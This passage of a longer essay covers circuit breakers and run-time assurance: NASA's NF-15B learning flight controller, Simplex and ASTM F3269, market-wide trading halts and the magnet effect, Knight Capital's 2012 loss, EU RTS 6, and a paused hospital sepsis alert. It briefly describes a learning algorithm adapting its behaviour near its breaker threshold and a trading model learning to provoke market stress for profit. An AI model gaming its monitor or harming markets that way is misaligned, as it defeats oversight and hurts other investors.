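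The networks were tiny. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, show seven adjustable weights for pitch, six for roll and ten for yaw. Each network multiplied its inputs by their weights and added up the results. Every 0.0125 seconds it changed each weight w according to the remaining error e and that weight's input x:

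Δw = −G · e · x · Δt

G sets the speed of learning. Another term, omitted here, damped the growth of the weights. A weight stopped changing when the error became small. The network was supposed to settle on whatever correction restored the normal response, without any information about what had broken.

The engineers simulated two kinds of failure. In one, they changed how the canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, moved in order to make the aircraft less stable. In the other, they froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. With it frozen, pulling the stick back produced half the expected pitching force and a strong unwanted roll.

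The engineers restricted the learning in several ways. A dead zone stopped a weight from changing unless the error exceeded 120% of the largest seen in moderately aggressive manoeuvres with a healthy aircraft. They capped the size of the weights, which limited the corrections the networks could command. They also ran the networks on a separate research processor and put limits and safety monitors in the more trusted processor that ran the flight-critical control laws. The monitors could disengage the experiment. Bosworth reports in a set of NASA slides that the only safety disengagements followed very aggressive pilot inputs.

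Adaptation helped with the canard failures but often made handling worse when the stabilator was frozen. In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues report how pilots rated holding a precise position in formation on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst. With the stabilator frozen, the average rating went from 4 without adaptation to 5 with it, and one pilot's rating went from 4 to 7. Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive rating would need more data. But the flights also revealed a tendency to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and make each swing larger.

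The cause was a poorly chosen input to each of the pitch and roll networks, one that included the correction the ordinary controller was already making for the error. That correction usually has the same sign as e, so the product e · x is positive whether the aircraft is rolling too far left or too far right. Errors in both directions therefore pushed the weight the same way, which raised the controller's gain. The link between the two processors also added a delay of four or five computing steps, about a twentieth of a second, which produced errors that no weight could remove. So the weight kept growing, the higher gain caused oscillations, and the oscillations made the weight grow faster. As in the X-15, the adaptive part increased the gain when it should have reduced it.

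The dead zones, which were meant to stop needless learning, did not prevent this, and they also blocked learning that the aircraft needed. Engineers had sized them for a healthy aircraft. In one test, a roll weight changed mostly in the first two seconds after the failure. It barely changed during the later oscillation because the dead zone blocked most of its input.

Burken and colleagues note that the basic design came with a mathematical proof that the tracking error and the weights would stay bounded. But a bounded error can still be large, and an oscillation doesn't have to keep growing to make it hard for a pilot to hold formation. Bosworth also mentions an "interesting interaction" between the pilot's adaptation and the system's, which is hard to capture in a proof about the controller.

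The redesign removed the troublesome input, used one dead zone for each axis instead of one for each weight, slowed the learning and made the weights decay. In new flights with control surface failures, Burken and colleagues found that the redesigned network performed significantly better than both the earlier network and the ordinary controller alone. Learning in flight can therefore help, but it took flight tests, with test pilots and a working controller underneath the network, to discover that the first version didn't help.

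### Run-time assurance and a braking example

The F-15's arrangement, with a learning component confined by monitors in a more trusted computer, resembles run-time assurance, the general name for designs like the Simplex architecture. The full version works in a loop:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor measures the state of the machine and calculates whether the trusted backup could still recover if the untrusted controller did its worst until the next check.
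3. If the backup could recover, the command goes through.
4. If not, the backup takes over, and it stays in control until the machine is safely inside the boundary again.

The difficulty is mostly in the second step. Suppose a driverless trolley is moving toward a wall at v = 20 metres per second, about 45 miles per hour, and the backup controller only brakes, at b = 5 metres per second squared. The braking distance is v²/2b, or 40 metres. A monitor that switched at 40 metres would still let the trolley hit the wall.

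The monitor checks the distance only every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to engage. For those t = 0.4 seconds the untrusted controller might be accelerating as hard as the motor allows, say a = 2 metres per second squared. The distance needed is

D = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b

The first two terms give 8.2 metres travelled before the brakes engage, and the last gives 43.3 metres of braking from the new speed of 20.8 metres per second, for a total of 51.4 metres. If sensor error can make the speed reading 0.5 metres per second too low and the distance reading 1 metre too high, the monitor has to switch at 54.7 metres.

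| What the boundary allows for | Switch at |
|---|---|
| Perfect, instant braking | 40.0 m |
| A delay of 0.4 s under full acceleration | 51.4 m |
| The delay and sensor errors | 54.7 m |
| The delay, sensor errors and a wet track (b = 3 m/s²) | 85.0 m |

The calculation holds even for a neural network that rewrites itself every second, as long as the network cannot exceed the motor's acceleration or interfere with the brakes. The engineers instead have to prove that the brakes deliver a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the delays never exceed 0.4 seconds, the sensors stay within their stated errors, and the switch works. Engineers are familiar with such requirements and can test most of them directly.

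The table also shows that the monitor can trip unnecessarily. A controller that always braked 50 metres from the wall would stop on a dry track with 4 metres to spare, but the monitor would override it every time. Allowing for a wet track adds another 30 metres over which the monitor would trip unnecessarily on dry days.

### Simplex, ASTM F3269 and the F-16

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, developed the Simplex architecture with colleagues in the 1990s, partly so that engineers could upgrade control software while it was running. His 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* argues that a system can use complicated software for performance if simple software guarantees its safety. One of his examples is the Boeing 777, which backs up its sophisticated flight control laws with simpler ones based on those of the older 747.

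Most machines have a state with more than one dimension, and for these the Simplex designers used a Lyapunov function to draw the boundary. The function assigns every state a number, somewhat like an energy, that always falls while the backup is in control. Engineers choose a limit so that every state below it meets the safety conditions. If the backup takes over below the limit, the number stays below it, so the machine can't reach an unsafe state.

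ASTM International, a standards body, turned the idea into an aviation standard, F3269. The 2017 version was for unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems generally. It describes how to put a monitor and one or more recovery functions around a "complex function", meaning one that is hard to assure by conventional methods. A learned controller is an obvious candidate. The standard provides the structure of the safety argument, but the manufacturer still has to work out the boundary for its own aircraft and show that the recovery function works.

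The best-known example in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which saved the unconscious F-16 pilot in 2016. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When the predicted path comes within a set margin of the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre. It therefore takes over at the edge of the safe set calculated for that fallback.

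Its designers ranked their three requirements: do no harm, do not impede, avoid collisions. The system must not cause a crash itself, and it must not interfere with a pilot who is flying low on purpose. Avoiding collisions comes last because fighter pilots fly close to the ground as part of their job, and they would switch off a system that kept taking over the controls. The designers accepted that the system would sometimes fail to trip when it should, in exchange for very few false trips, and they let the pilot override it.

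The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System to operational F-16s in 2014, and by the early 2020s credited it with saving about ten aircraft. This is strong evidence that an automatic monitor and backup can work in a difficult setting. It is weaker evidence for machines whose dynamics are poorly understood, because engineers knew the F-16's dynamics thoroughly before anyone wrote the software. The count of saves also leaves out cases where the system should have intervened but didn't.

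### Where run-time assurance fails

If the engineers are wrong about the dynamics, the trolley can crash even without a programming error. Suppose they set the boundary at 54.7 metres for dry track, and the track is wet. In the worst case, the monitor and the brakes both work as designed and the trolley still hits the wall at about 12 metres per second.

A faulty sensor can do similar damage when the monitor shares it with the controller. If the speed sensor reads 15 metres per second when the true speed is 20, the monitor waits until the wall is 33.9 metres away, and the trolley can hit the wall at 13 metres per second. The X-15's electrical fault was similar because a single source of noise disturbed the controller, the pilot's instruments and the data on the ground at once. Separate sensors help, as long as they don't share a power supply or a blind spot.

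Some systems have no reliable backup. A trolley can brake and an F-16 can climb, but an aircraft that is unstable without its controller has no safe passive state, and a car that stops in the wrong place is a hazard. Damage makes a backup even harder to trust. The F-15's network was meant to take over some of the work when the ordinary controller no longer matched the aircraft, but that controller was also the fallback. This was acceptable in the tests because the failures were simulated and the aircraft remained flyable without adaptation. After real damage, the ordinary controller might be the worse of the two. Run-time assurance is therefore more convincing when adaptation improves performance in known conditions than when it is the only thing keeping the machine under control.

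### EASA and the FAA on learning in operation

The X-15 and the F-15 were research aircraft flown by test pilots. A manufacturer would need a regulator's approval to sell an airliner with a controller that learns in flight. Going into 2026, the main guidance on the subject was still a concept paper that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published in March 2024, on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The paper covers models that developers train beforehand and freeze at the time of approval, like the ACAS Xu networks, and excludes learning in operation.

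The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* the same year. The roadmap separates "learned" AI (locked algorithms) from "learning" AI (adaptive algorithms) and treats assuring the safety of learning AI as a different problem. Neither document gives manufacturers a worked-out method for certifying a flight-critical component that learns in the air.

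Manufacturers could still retrain a system periodically on the ground, test each new version and submit it as a change to an approved design. For learning in flight, a run-time assurance argument in the style of F3269 seems the most plausible route, because the regulator could concentrate on the monitor and the backup. Approvals would probably have to begin with functions an aircraft can safely lose, such as an optimiser that saves fuel within fixed limits. Adaptive control of a damaged aircraft, the use that motivated the F-15 programme, would be among the hardest to approve.

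## Financial markets: trading halts and firms' kill functions

The term "circuit breaker" in machine learning proposals comes from stock exchanges, which adopted rules in 1988 for halting trading after a sharp fall. Traders know the threshold and can change what they do as the price approaches it. This problem doesn't arise with an F-16, which falls the same way whatever height its monitor acts at. Trading firms also have their own automatic limits and kill switches alongside the programs that send their orders. In 2012 Knight Capital lost over $460 million after leaving one of these limits unconnected.

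### Market-wide halts from 1987 to 2020

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which tracks 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. A presidential task force concluded that parts of the market had in effect shut down, and that planned halts would be better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the American exchanges and their self-regulator with advisers from six trading and investment firms, covers the history since then.

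The first rules stopped trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day and for two hours if it fell 400. Those were falls of 12% and 19% in 1988, but became smaller percentages as the Dow rose. The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points in early 1997. On 27 October that year, the Dow lost 350 points, only 4.54%, and trading stopped for the first time under the rules. After the half-hour halt, the Dow dropped another 200 points in 24 minutes and hit the second trigger, which closed the market for the day.

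Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) judged this a false trip. The Dow had fallen as far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they found little evidence that buyers had disappeared. Nobody had changed the breaker since January, but the market had moved. A locked threshold can therefore become outdated, as a locked algorithm can.

The exchanges then switched to percentage thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%, which turned out to be too wide. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and recovered within minutes. One security in seven dropped by more than 10% from its price at 2:40, and some traded for a penny. The breaker didn't trip, and a slightly larger fall in the Dow wouldn't have tripped it either, because the rules allowed no 10% halt after 2:30. A separate safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading for five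 seconds in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Prices began to recover soon afterwards, which suggests that the pause helped but doesn't prove it.

Under the present rules, which NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) summarises, exchanges compare the S&P 500 with its close on the previous day:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens |
|---|---|
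| 7% | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day |

The monitor is a computer that receives a new index value every second. The fallback is a closed market, which reopens with an auction for each stock on its home exchange. These halts occurred four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The figures below, from the MWCB Working Group, are relative to the previous close.

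| March 2020 | Halt began | Low for the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halts worked mechanically. More than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading each time, although on 16 March the breaker tripped one second after the opening, before most S&P 500 companies had completed their opening auctions. The CME stopped its futures trading manually after its staff heard the announcement on a conference call, and about 4,400 contracts were traded in the minute or so this took. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades made after the halts began.

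Whether the halts helped is less clear. The MWCB Working Group found that price quotes became steadier after trading resumed and concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. According to DerivSource, the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, also found that returns stabilised and selling pressure eased. But a breaker trips at the most extreme moments, which tend to pass anyway, and nobody can observe the same mornings without a halt. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports that the finance professor Hui Chen saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" in the same events as the index neared the threshold. Chen thinks the market would probably have been fine if it had stayed open.

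The SEC approved permanent circuit-breaker rules in March 2022, after receiving no comments on the proposal (Federal Register, 2022). The rules require the exchange to take part in every industry-wide test of the breaker and to work with the other exchanges to analyse and report on any halt. A mandate for learning systems would need similar testing and reporting duties, since a breaker that trips once in 20 years can stop working without anyone noticing.

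### Price bands and the morning of 24 August 2015

A market-wide halt does not protect a single stock that collapses on its own, as some did in the flash crash. According to the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*, the agency approved trial breakers for individual stocks in June 2010 and a replacement, called "limit up-limit down", in May 2012. The newer system bars exchanges from trading a stock outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5% either way during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

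Because the band moves with the price, it limits how fast a stock can fall but not how far. A stock that slid steadily by 4% every ten minutes could lose most of its value in a day without triggering a pause.

On Monday 24 August 2015, amid worry about the Chinese economy, prices fell before the exchanges opened. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) records that by then the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 was down more than 5% and E-mini futures had reached the 5% limit on their overnight fall. Many of the trading pauses that followed were in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares but trade as a single share. Normally, if a fund gets cheaper than its basket, traders buy the fund and sell the shares until the two prices match. That morning, safeguards meant to prevent a disorderly start kept nearly half of the underlying shares from trading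 at the opening on the New York Stock Exchange. Fund prices then plunged, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

The result was 1,278 trading pauses. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that they affected 327 funds and similar products, which means many must have paused repeatedly. The S&P 500 fell by less than 6%, and the market-wide breaker did not trigger.

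Each safeguard could follow its own rules and still make matters worse for the others. The delayed openings protected individual shares but removed the information that traders needed to price the funds. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) adds that the exchanges halted trading and responded inconsistently. Interacting AI agents could have the same problem if each developer designed its own circuit breaker and nobody tested the breakers together.

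The reopening rule also affects whether trading pauses again. If a fund reopens at an absurdly low price, the new band forms around that price, and the recovery can trigger another pause. After the market-wide halts of March 2020 ended, the MWCB Working Group generally saw more pauses for rising too fast than for falling too fast. Some exchanges used a collar on the reopening auction, extending the auction if the price would have been outside it. Funds on those exchanges were less likely to pause again than funds without such a collar.

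### China's four days with a breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the index had fallen 5% by 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed after 15 minutes, and the loss reached 7% at 1:33. The next day the regulator defended the mechanism and asked for time, as Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated markets plunge* reported. On 7 January the index fell 5% by 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the opening, and the loss reached 7% at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. These times come from *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* by Jian, Zhu and colleagues. That evening the regulator suspended the breaker because it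 had decided that the "negative effect" outweighed the positive one, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

Analysts told Fortune that the triggers were too low and too close together. American regulators had reached almost the same conclusion about their own breaker after October 1997. Once a 5% fall had paused trading in China, a further fall of two percentage points would stop it until the next day, so anyone who might need cash had a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed.

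The breaker was probably not the only cause. Weak results from a survey of Chinese factories came out on 4 January, and on 7 January the central bank set a lower reference rate for the yuan. Jian and colleagues think the new rule was the main difference from the calm weeks before it, but their report of no major economic news during the four days seems doubtful. Even so, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to steady the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information.

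### The magnet effect

Economists use the term "magnet effect" for the possibility that a nearby threshold speeds up the fall it is meant to stop. The simplest explanation is that investors who planned to sell later sell now because trading may soon halt.

Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, showed that the effect can arise even among fully informed investors who never panic. Their model has two kinds of investor, who trade a stock and a riskless bond. At the end of the day the stock pays an amount D, which changes during the day according to

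dD = μD dt + σD dZ

Here μ is the average growth rate, σ is the size of the random shocks and dZ is the shock itself. One investor knows the true growth rate, while the other believes it is μ + δ, where δ rises after good news and falls after bad news. After a run of bad news, the second investor is therefore the more pessimistic one. The market closes for the rest of the day once the price S falls to (1 − α)S₀, where S₀ is the opening price. For a 7% breaker, α is 0.07.

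While the market is open, the optimist borrows from the pessimist to buy extra stock. The optimist can tolerate this debt because they can sell gradually as the price falls and repay the loan. After a closure no one can sell, and a large enough fall in D would bankrupt an optimist who was still in debt. Each investor in the model values final wealth W at ln(W), which goes to minus infinity as W approaches zero, so the optimist will not accept any chance of ruin and must repay all the borrowing by the time the market closes. The pessimist has to buy the stock that the optimist sells, and will do so only at the pessimist's own valuation.

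A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a stock opened at $100 and the breaker trips at $93. After some bad news the optimist thinks the stock is worth $96 and the pessimist thinks $93. The optimist has 90% of the wealth. In an open market without a breaker, the price is roughly an average weighted by wealth:

0.9 × $96 + 0.1 × $93 = $95.70

With the breaker, the price at closure has to equal the pessimist's valuation of $93, which is also the price that triggers the halt. News that would have caused a fall of 4.3% now causes a fall of 7% and a halt. If the two investors had equal wealth, the price without a breaker would be $94.50, so the breaker would add less to the fall. This is why Chen and colleagues find, surprisingly, that a breaker does more damage when pessimists hold less of the money.

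Investors foresee all this, so the optimist starts reducing debt before the threshold, and prices become more volatile as they approach it. The breaker makes very wide daily price ranges rarer but moderate ones more common. A regulator who sets the threshold using data from a period without a breaker will underestimate how often it will trip, because nobody was selling to escape a halt then. The regulator may therefore set the threshold too tight, as China perhaps did.

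Chen and colleagues deliberately left panic, mistaken orders and missing information out of this model, so a halt in it can only do harm. They offer the model as a way to measure that harm, and measuring the benefit requires another model. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) suggests one possible benefit. It compares a crash to a bank run, with people selling because they expect others to sell, and a pause might interrupt that selling. But the monitor registers the same 7% fall whether it comes from a run or from real news about a pandemic.

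The empirical evidence is mixed. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024, *Journal of Finance*) tested the model on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. According to Vereckey's summary, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely as the market approached the threshold, with volatility rising faster close to it. These results fit the model, but a 6% fall in a morning usually coincides with terrible news, which would also raise volatility, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect is due to the breaker.

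Jian and colleagues made a better comparison, between Chinese index futures during the four days with a breaker and a period without one when the index moved enough to have tripped it. Only with the breaker in force did sudden price jumps become more likely as the index neared the threshold. Demand to trade rose too, while the supply of offers stayed about the same. Ordinary volatility and the chance of a further price fall did not change, so they found the magnet effect in only one of the three forms they tested, and from very few days of data. They also list earlier studies on both sides, most of them about price limits on single stocks.

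The MWCB Working Group saw no magnet effect in March 2020. After each 7% halt the index fell further, to a different low each day, but it never reached 13%. On 11 March it fell 6.07% and turned back without tripping the breaker. The low of 12.2% on 16 March is decent evidence against a strong pull toward 13%. But the lows after a halt are little evidence of what happened in the minutes before it, which is when the model predicts the effect.

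Vereckey reports that Chen advises setting wider thresholds in markets that normally move more, and looking for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on price alone. This seems right, but it makes the trigger harder to specify and easier to dispute. The advice also matters outside finance, because an algorithm that keeps learning and loses reward whenever its breaker trips may learn to behave differently near the threshold. Its designers would then be relying on test data from before that change.

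### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a brokerage that handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares. Its SMARS program split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 programmers moved this counter to another part of SMARS and did not test Power Peg again. After that, Power Peg would have kept sending child orders even when the parent order was filled, but no one was using it.

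In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight SMARS servers when copying the new code, and Knight didn't require a second person to check the work.

The first warnings came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, 89 minutes before the market opened. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them.

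When trading began at 9:30, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but could not pass this on to SMARS. SMARS made about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second.

Soon after the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that collected trades Knight's systems could not match to an order. Their screen did not display the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians tried to find the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This left Power Peg on those servers too, and it began sending orders from them.

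Reverting to an earlier version is a common fallback for software, but here the earlier version was the dangerous one. Disconnecting SMARS would have been better, but the SEC found that Knight had no procedures for when to do so. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost over $460 million, roughly $10 million per minute of trading.

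Knight had partial versions of some of the controls that could have stopped this much earlier. The account where the positions collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that blocked orders. Knight's unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have exceeded its limit in under a second if all the positions passed through it.

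| Control | When it would have acted |
|---|---|
| Staff alert on the "Power Peg disabled" emails | 8:01 a.m., if someone responded |
| Comparison of orders leaving SMARS with orders entering it | Soon after 9:30, at the first excess order |
| The $2 million limit, linked to order entry | About a second into the runaway trading |
| Knight's existing cap on order prices | Never, because it did not cover these orders |
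| Staff watching the position screen | They noticed near the opening but had no rule for stopping |

Even if the linked limit had taken ten seconds to stop the orders, Knight would have built up a position of about $25 million and, at the actual ratio of loss to position, lost about $1.7 million. A tight limit on an account that pooled trades from several sources might also have tripped on ordinary busy days. Still, Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

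SMARS wasn't a learning algorithm, but the case is still useful for learning systems because a breaker on outgoing orders can work without information about why the orders are wrong. The same $2 million limit would stop a neural network that had learned to send bad orders.

Knight is also evidence against the argument that firms need no mandate where they lose their own money first. It had a strong financial reason to connect a limit it had already set, but had not done so. It had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when a trading desk used test data by mistake, and it fixed that fault without reviewing its controls more widely. Other investors also bought and sold at distorted prices in August 2012. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% during the 45 minutes, and Knight made more than half of all trades.

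The case gives little support for mandates either. A federal rule on such controls had applied to Knight for over a year. Knight's compliance department had reviewed its systems and concluded that they met the rule, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive had signed the required annual certificate, but because of a drafting error it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

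### Rule 15c3-5 and RTS 6

Knight broke Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to a market. Their controls must be "reasonably designed" to block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that are outside set limits on price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. The broker has to review the whole system at least once a year, and the chief executive has to certify it.

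These controls act before an order reaches the market, so in effect the rule requires an automatic circuit breaker on a firm's orders. The firm sets its own limits. This is sensible, since a limit that suits a large bank would be useless for a small broker, but a firm can also comply with limits that are too loose. The rule doesn't mention machine learning.

The European Union requires more detailed controls. Trading venues must be able to halt trading after a large price move, as A&O Shearman's *European Securities and Markets Authority Publishes Evidence on Market Impacts* (2020) explains, and a regulation known as RTS 6 has governed the firms that trade by algorithm since January 2018. Its main requirements for those firms are:

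- **Testing.** A firm must have a method for testing an algorithm before it deploys or substantially updates it, and must keep the test environment separate from live trading. It then has to release the algorithm within preset limits, for example on the number of instruments it trades.
- **Pre-trade limits.** The firm must cap the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages it sends. It must also set a maximum number of times a strategy may execute repeatedly. Past that number the system switches off automatically until a designated person turns it back on.
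- **Monitoring.** Staff must watch trading in real time, with automatic alerts within five seconds of a relevant event.
- **Kill functionality.** The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, at any or all venues, immediately.
- **Annual validation.** Every year the firm has to assess its algorithms and controls and stress-test them, including at twice its highest recent message and trading volumes.

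The kill functionality is a shutdown capability, while the cap on repeated executions is a circuit breaker with its own restart rule. The cap is the RTS 6 requirement closest to what Knight lacked. The kill functionality cancels orders but does not undo trades, so if Knight had used one after 20 minutes, it would still have had billions of dollars of shares to sell.

These controls partly worked at Citigroup in London in May 2022, when a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which fined the bank in 2024, automatic hard limits blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up listing 711 warnings without reading them all. Like Knight's 97 emails, the warnings reached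 a person but did not prevent the error, whereas the hard limits worked where the bank had set them.

Neither Rule 15c3-5 nor RTS 6 has separate requirements for algorithms that learn. The pre-trade limits work equally well for such algorithms, because the monitor only has to measure an order's price and size.

The testing duties fit adaptive algorithms less well. RTS 6 requires tests before a "substantial update", and it is unclear whether an algorithm that adjusts its own parameters after every trade ever undergoes one. A firm could argue that each adjustment is too small to count. An algorithm that retrains every night goes through about 250 versions between annual validations. The EU's AI Act does not fill this gap, because the only financial uses on its high-risk list are credit scoring and life and health insurance pricing.

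Order limits also miss harm caused by a series of orders that are each within the limits. A learning algorithm might discover that a burst of small purchases attracts other buyers, and that it can then sell to them at a higher price. RTS 6 requires firms to monitor their trading for signs of manipulation, but the monitoring has to recognise a pattern, and a learning algorithm may find patterns that the monitor's designers never considered.

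### Financial authorities on AI trading, 2024 to 2025

In its Global Financial Stability Report of October 2024, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found that over half of patent applications on algorithmic trading each year since 2020 had AI content, compared with 19% in 2017. Exchange-traded funds that used AI to choose their investments replaced their holdings about once a month, while a typical actively managed equity fund took more than a year. The IMF advised regulators to consider adding circuit breakers or changing existing ones, in case AI-driven trading causes flash crashes.

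A month later the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned that firms relying on the same models and data could make the same trades. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the same concern, and added that a model trained to make money might learn that it profits from market stress and act to make stress more likely. This would be hard to catch with any breaker based on the algorithm's own losses, because the algorithm would be making a profit while it did the damage.

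The three bodies were warning about what could happen, and none traced an actual crash to a learning algorithm. The flash crash of 2010 offers some evidence of what happens when many automated systems respond alike. The SEC and the US futures regulator found in their joint report that many firms' trading systems had paused automatically when prices moved sharply. Each pause was a reasonable precaution for the firm, but together the pauses removed many of the buyers, and some sell orders then met only placeholder bids of a penny. If firms adopt similar learning algorithms with similar loss limits, their breakers could trip at the same time and deepen a fall. Rule 15c3-5 and RTS 6 regulate each firm's limits separately, so a firm can comply fully with either and still add to this risk.

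## Medical algorithms: a sepsis alert switched off and rules for planned changes

A trading firm's order limit works because an order's price and size are easy to measure. Deciding when to halt a medical algorithm is harder, because one that has started giving bad advice can look much like one responding correctly to sicker patients. The University of Michigan's hospital faced this problem in April 2020, when it switched off an algorithm that warned staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

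### The Epic Sepsis Model in spring 2020

The warnings came from the Epic Sepsis Model, part of the patient-record software that Epic Systems sells to hospitals. The model calculates a risk score from each patient's record and updates it during the stay. If the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, staff receive an alert.

When COVID-19 arrived, hospitals cancelled elective surgery and lost many of their healthier patients. The new patients had a viral disease that can cause fever and other signs of bacterial sepsis. Nurses at Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. According to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*, the committee that governs clinical AI there made the decision.

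In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether the nurses' reports matched the number of alerts. They collected the model's scores from four health systems, including Michigan's, between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned the hospitals' data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case, applied the same threshold everywhere, a score of 6, and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The figures below are daily averages for all 24 hospitals combined.

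| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the week beginning 21 days after, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. If the only change had been that 3,525 patients without alerts went home, the share of patients with alerts would have risen from 9% to 14%. The rest of the rise, to 21%, came from additional alerts. The pattern was clearer in large hospitals than in small ones, where the share rose in some and fell in others.

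Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the model had become less accurate, and many of the extra alerts may have been right. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) reports that 28.2% of patients who tested positive for the virus at five Massachusetts hospitals had sepsis caused by it. But hospitals had built their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis, and antibiotics don't treat a virus. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers on the 24-hospital study, pointed out in Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only a limited number of alerts. An accurate alert can therefore do harm by taking a nurse away from another patient.

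Michigan had a shutdown capability but no circuit breaker. Nurses did the monitoring, and a committee decided to stop the alerts. This worked better than at Knight Capital, where staff also noticed the problem but had no procedure for disconnecting the system. Stopping the alerts took weeks, which was tolerable because a bad alert is only advice to a nurse, while each of Knight's bad orders became a trade.

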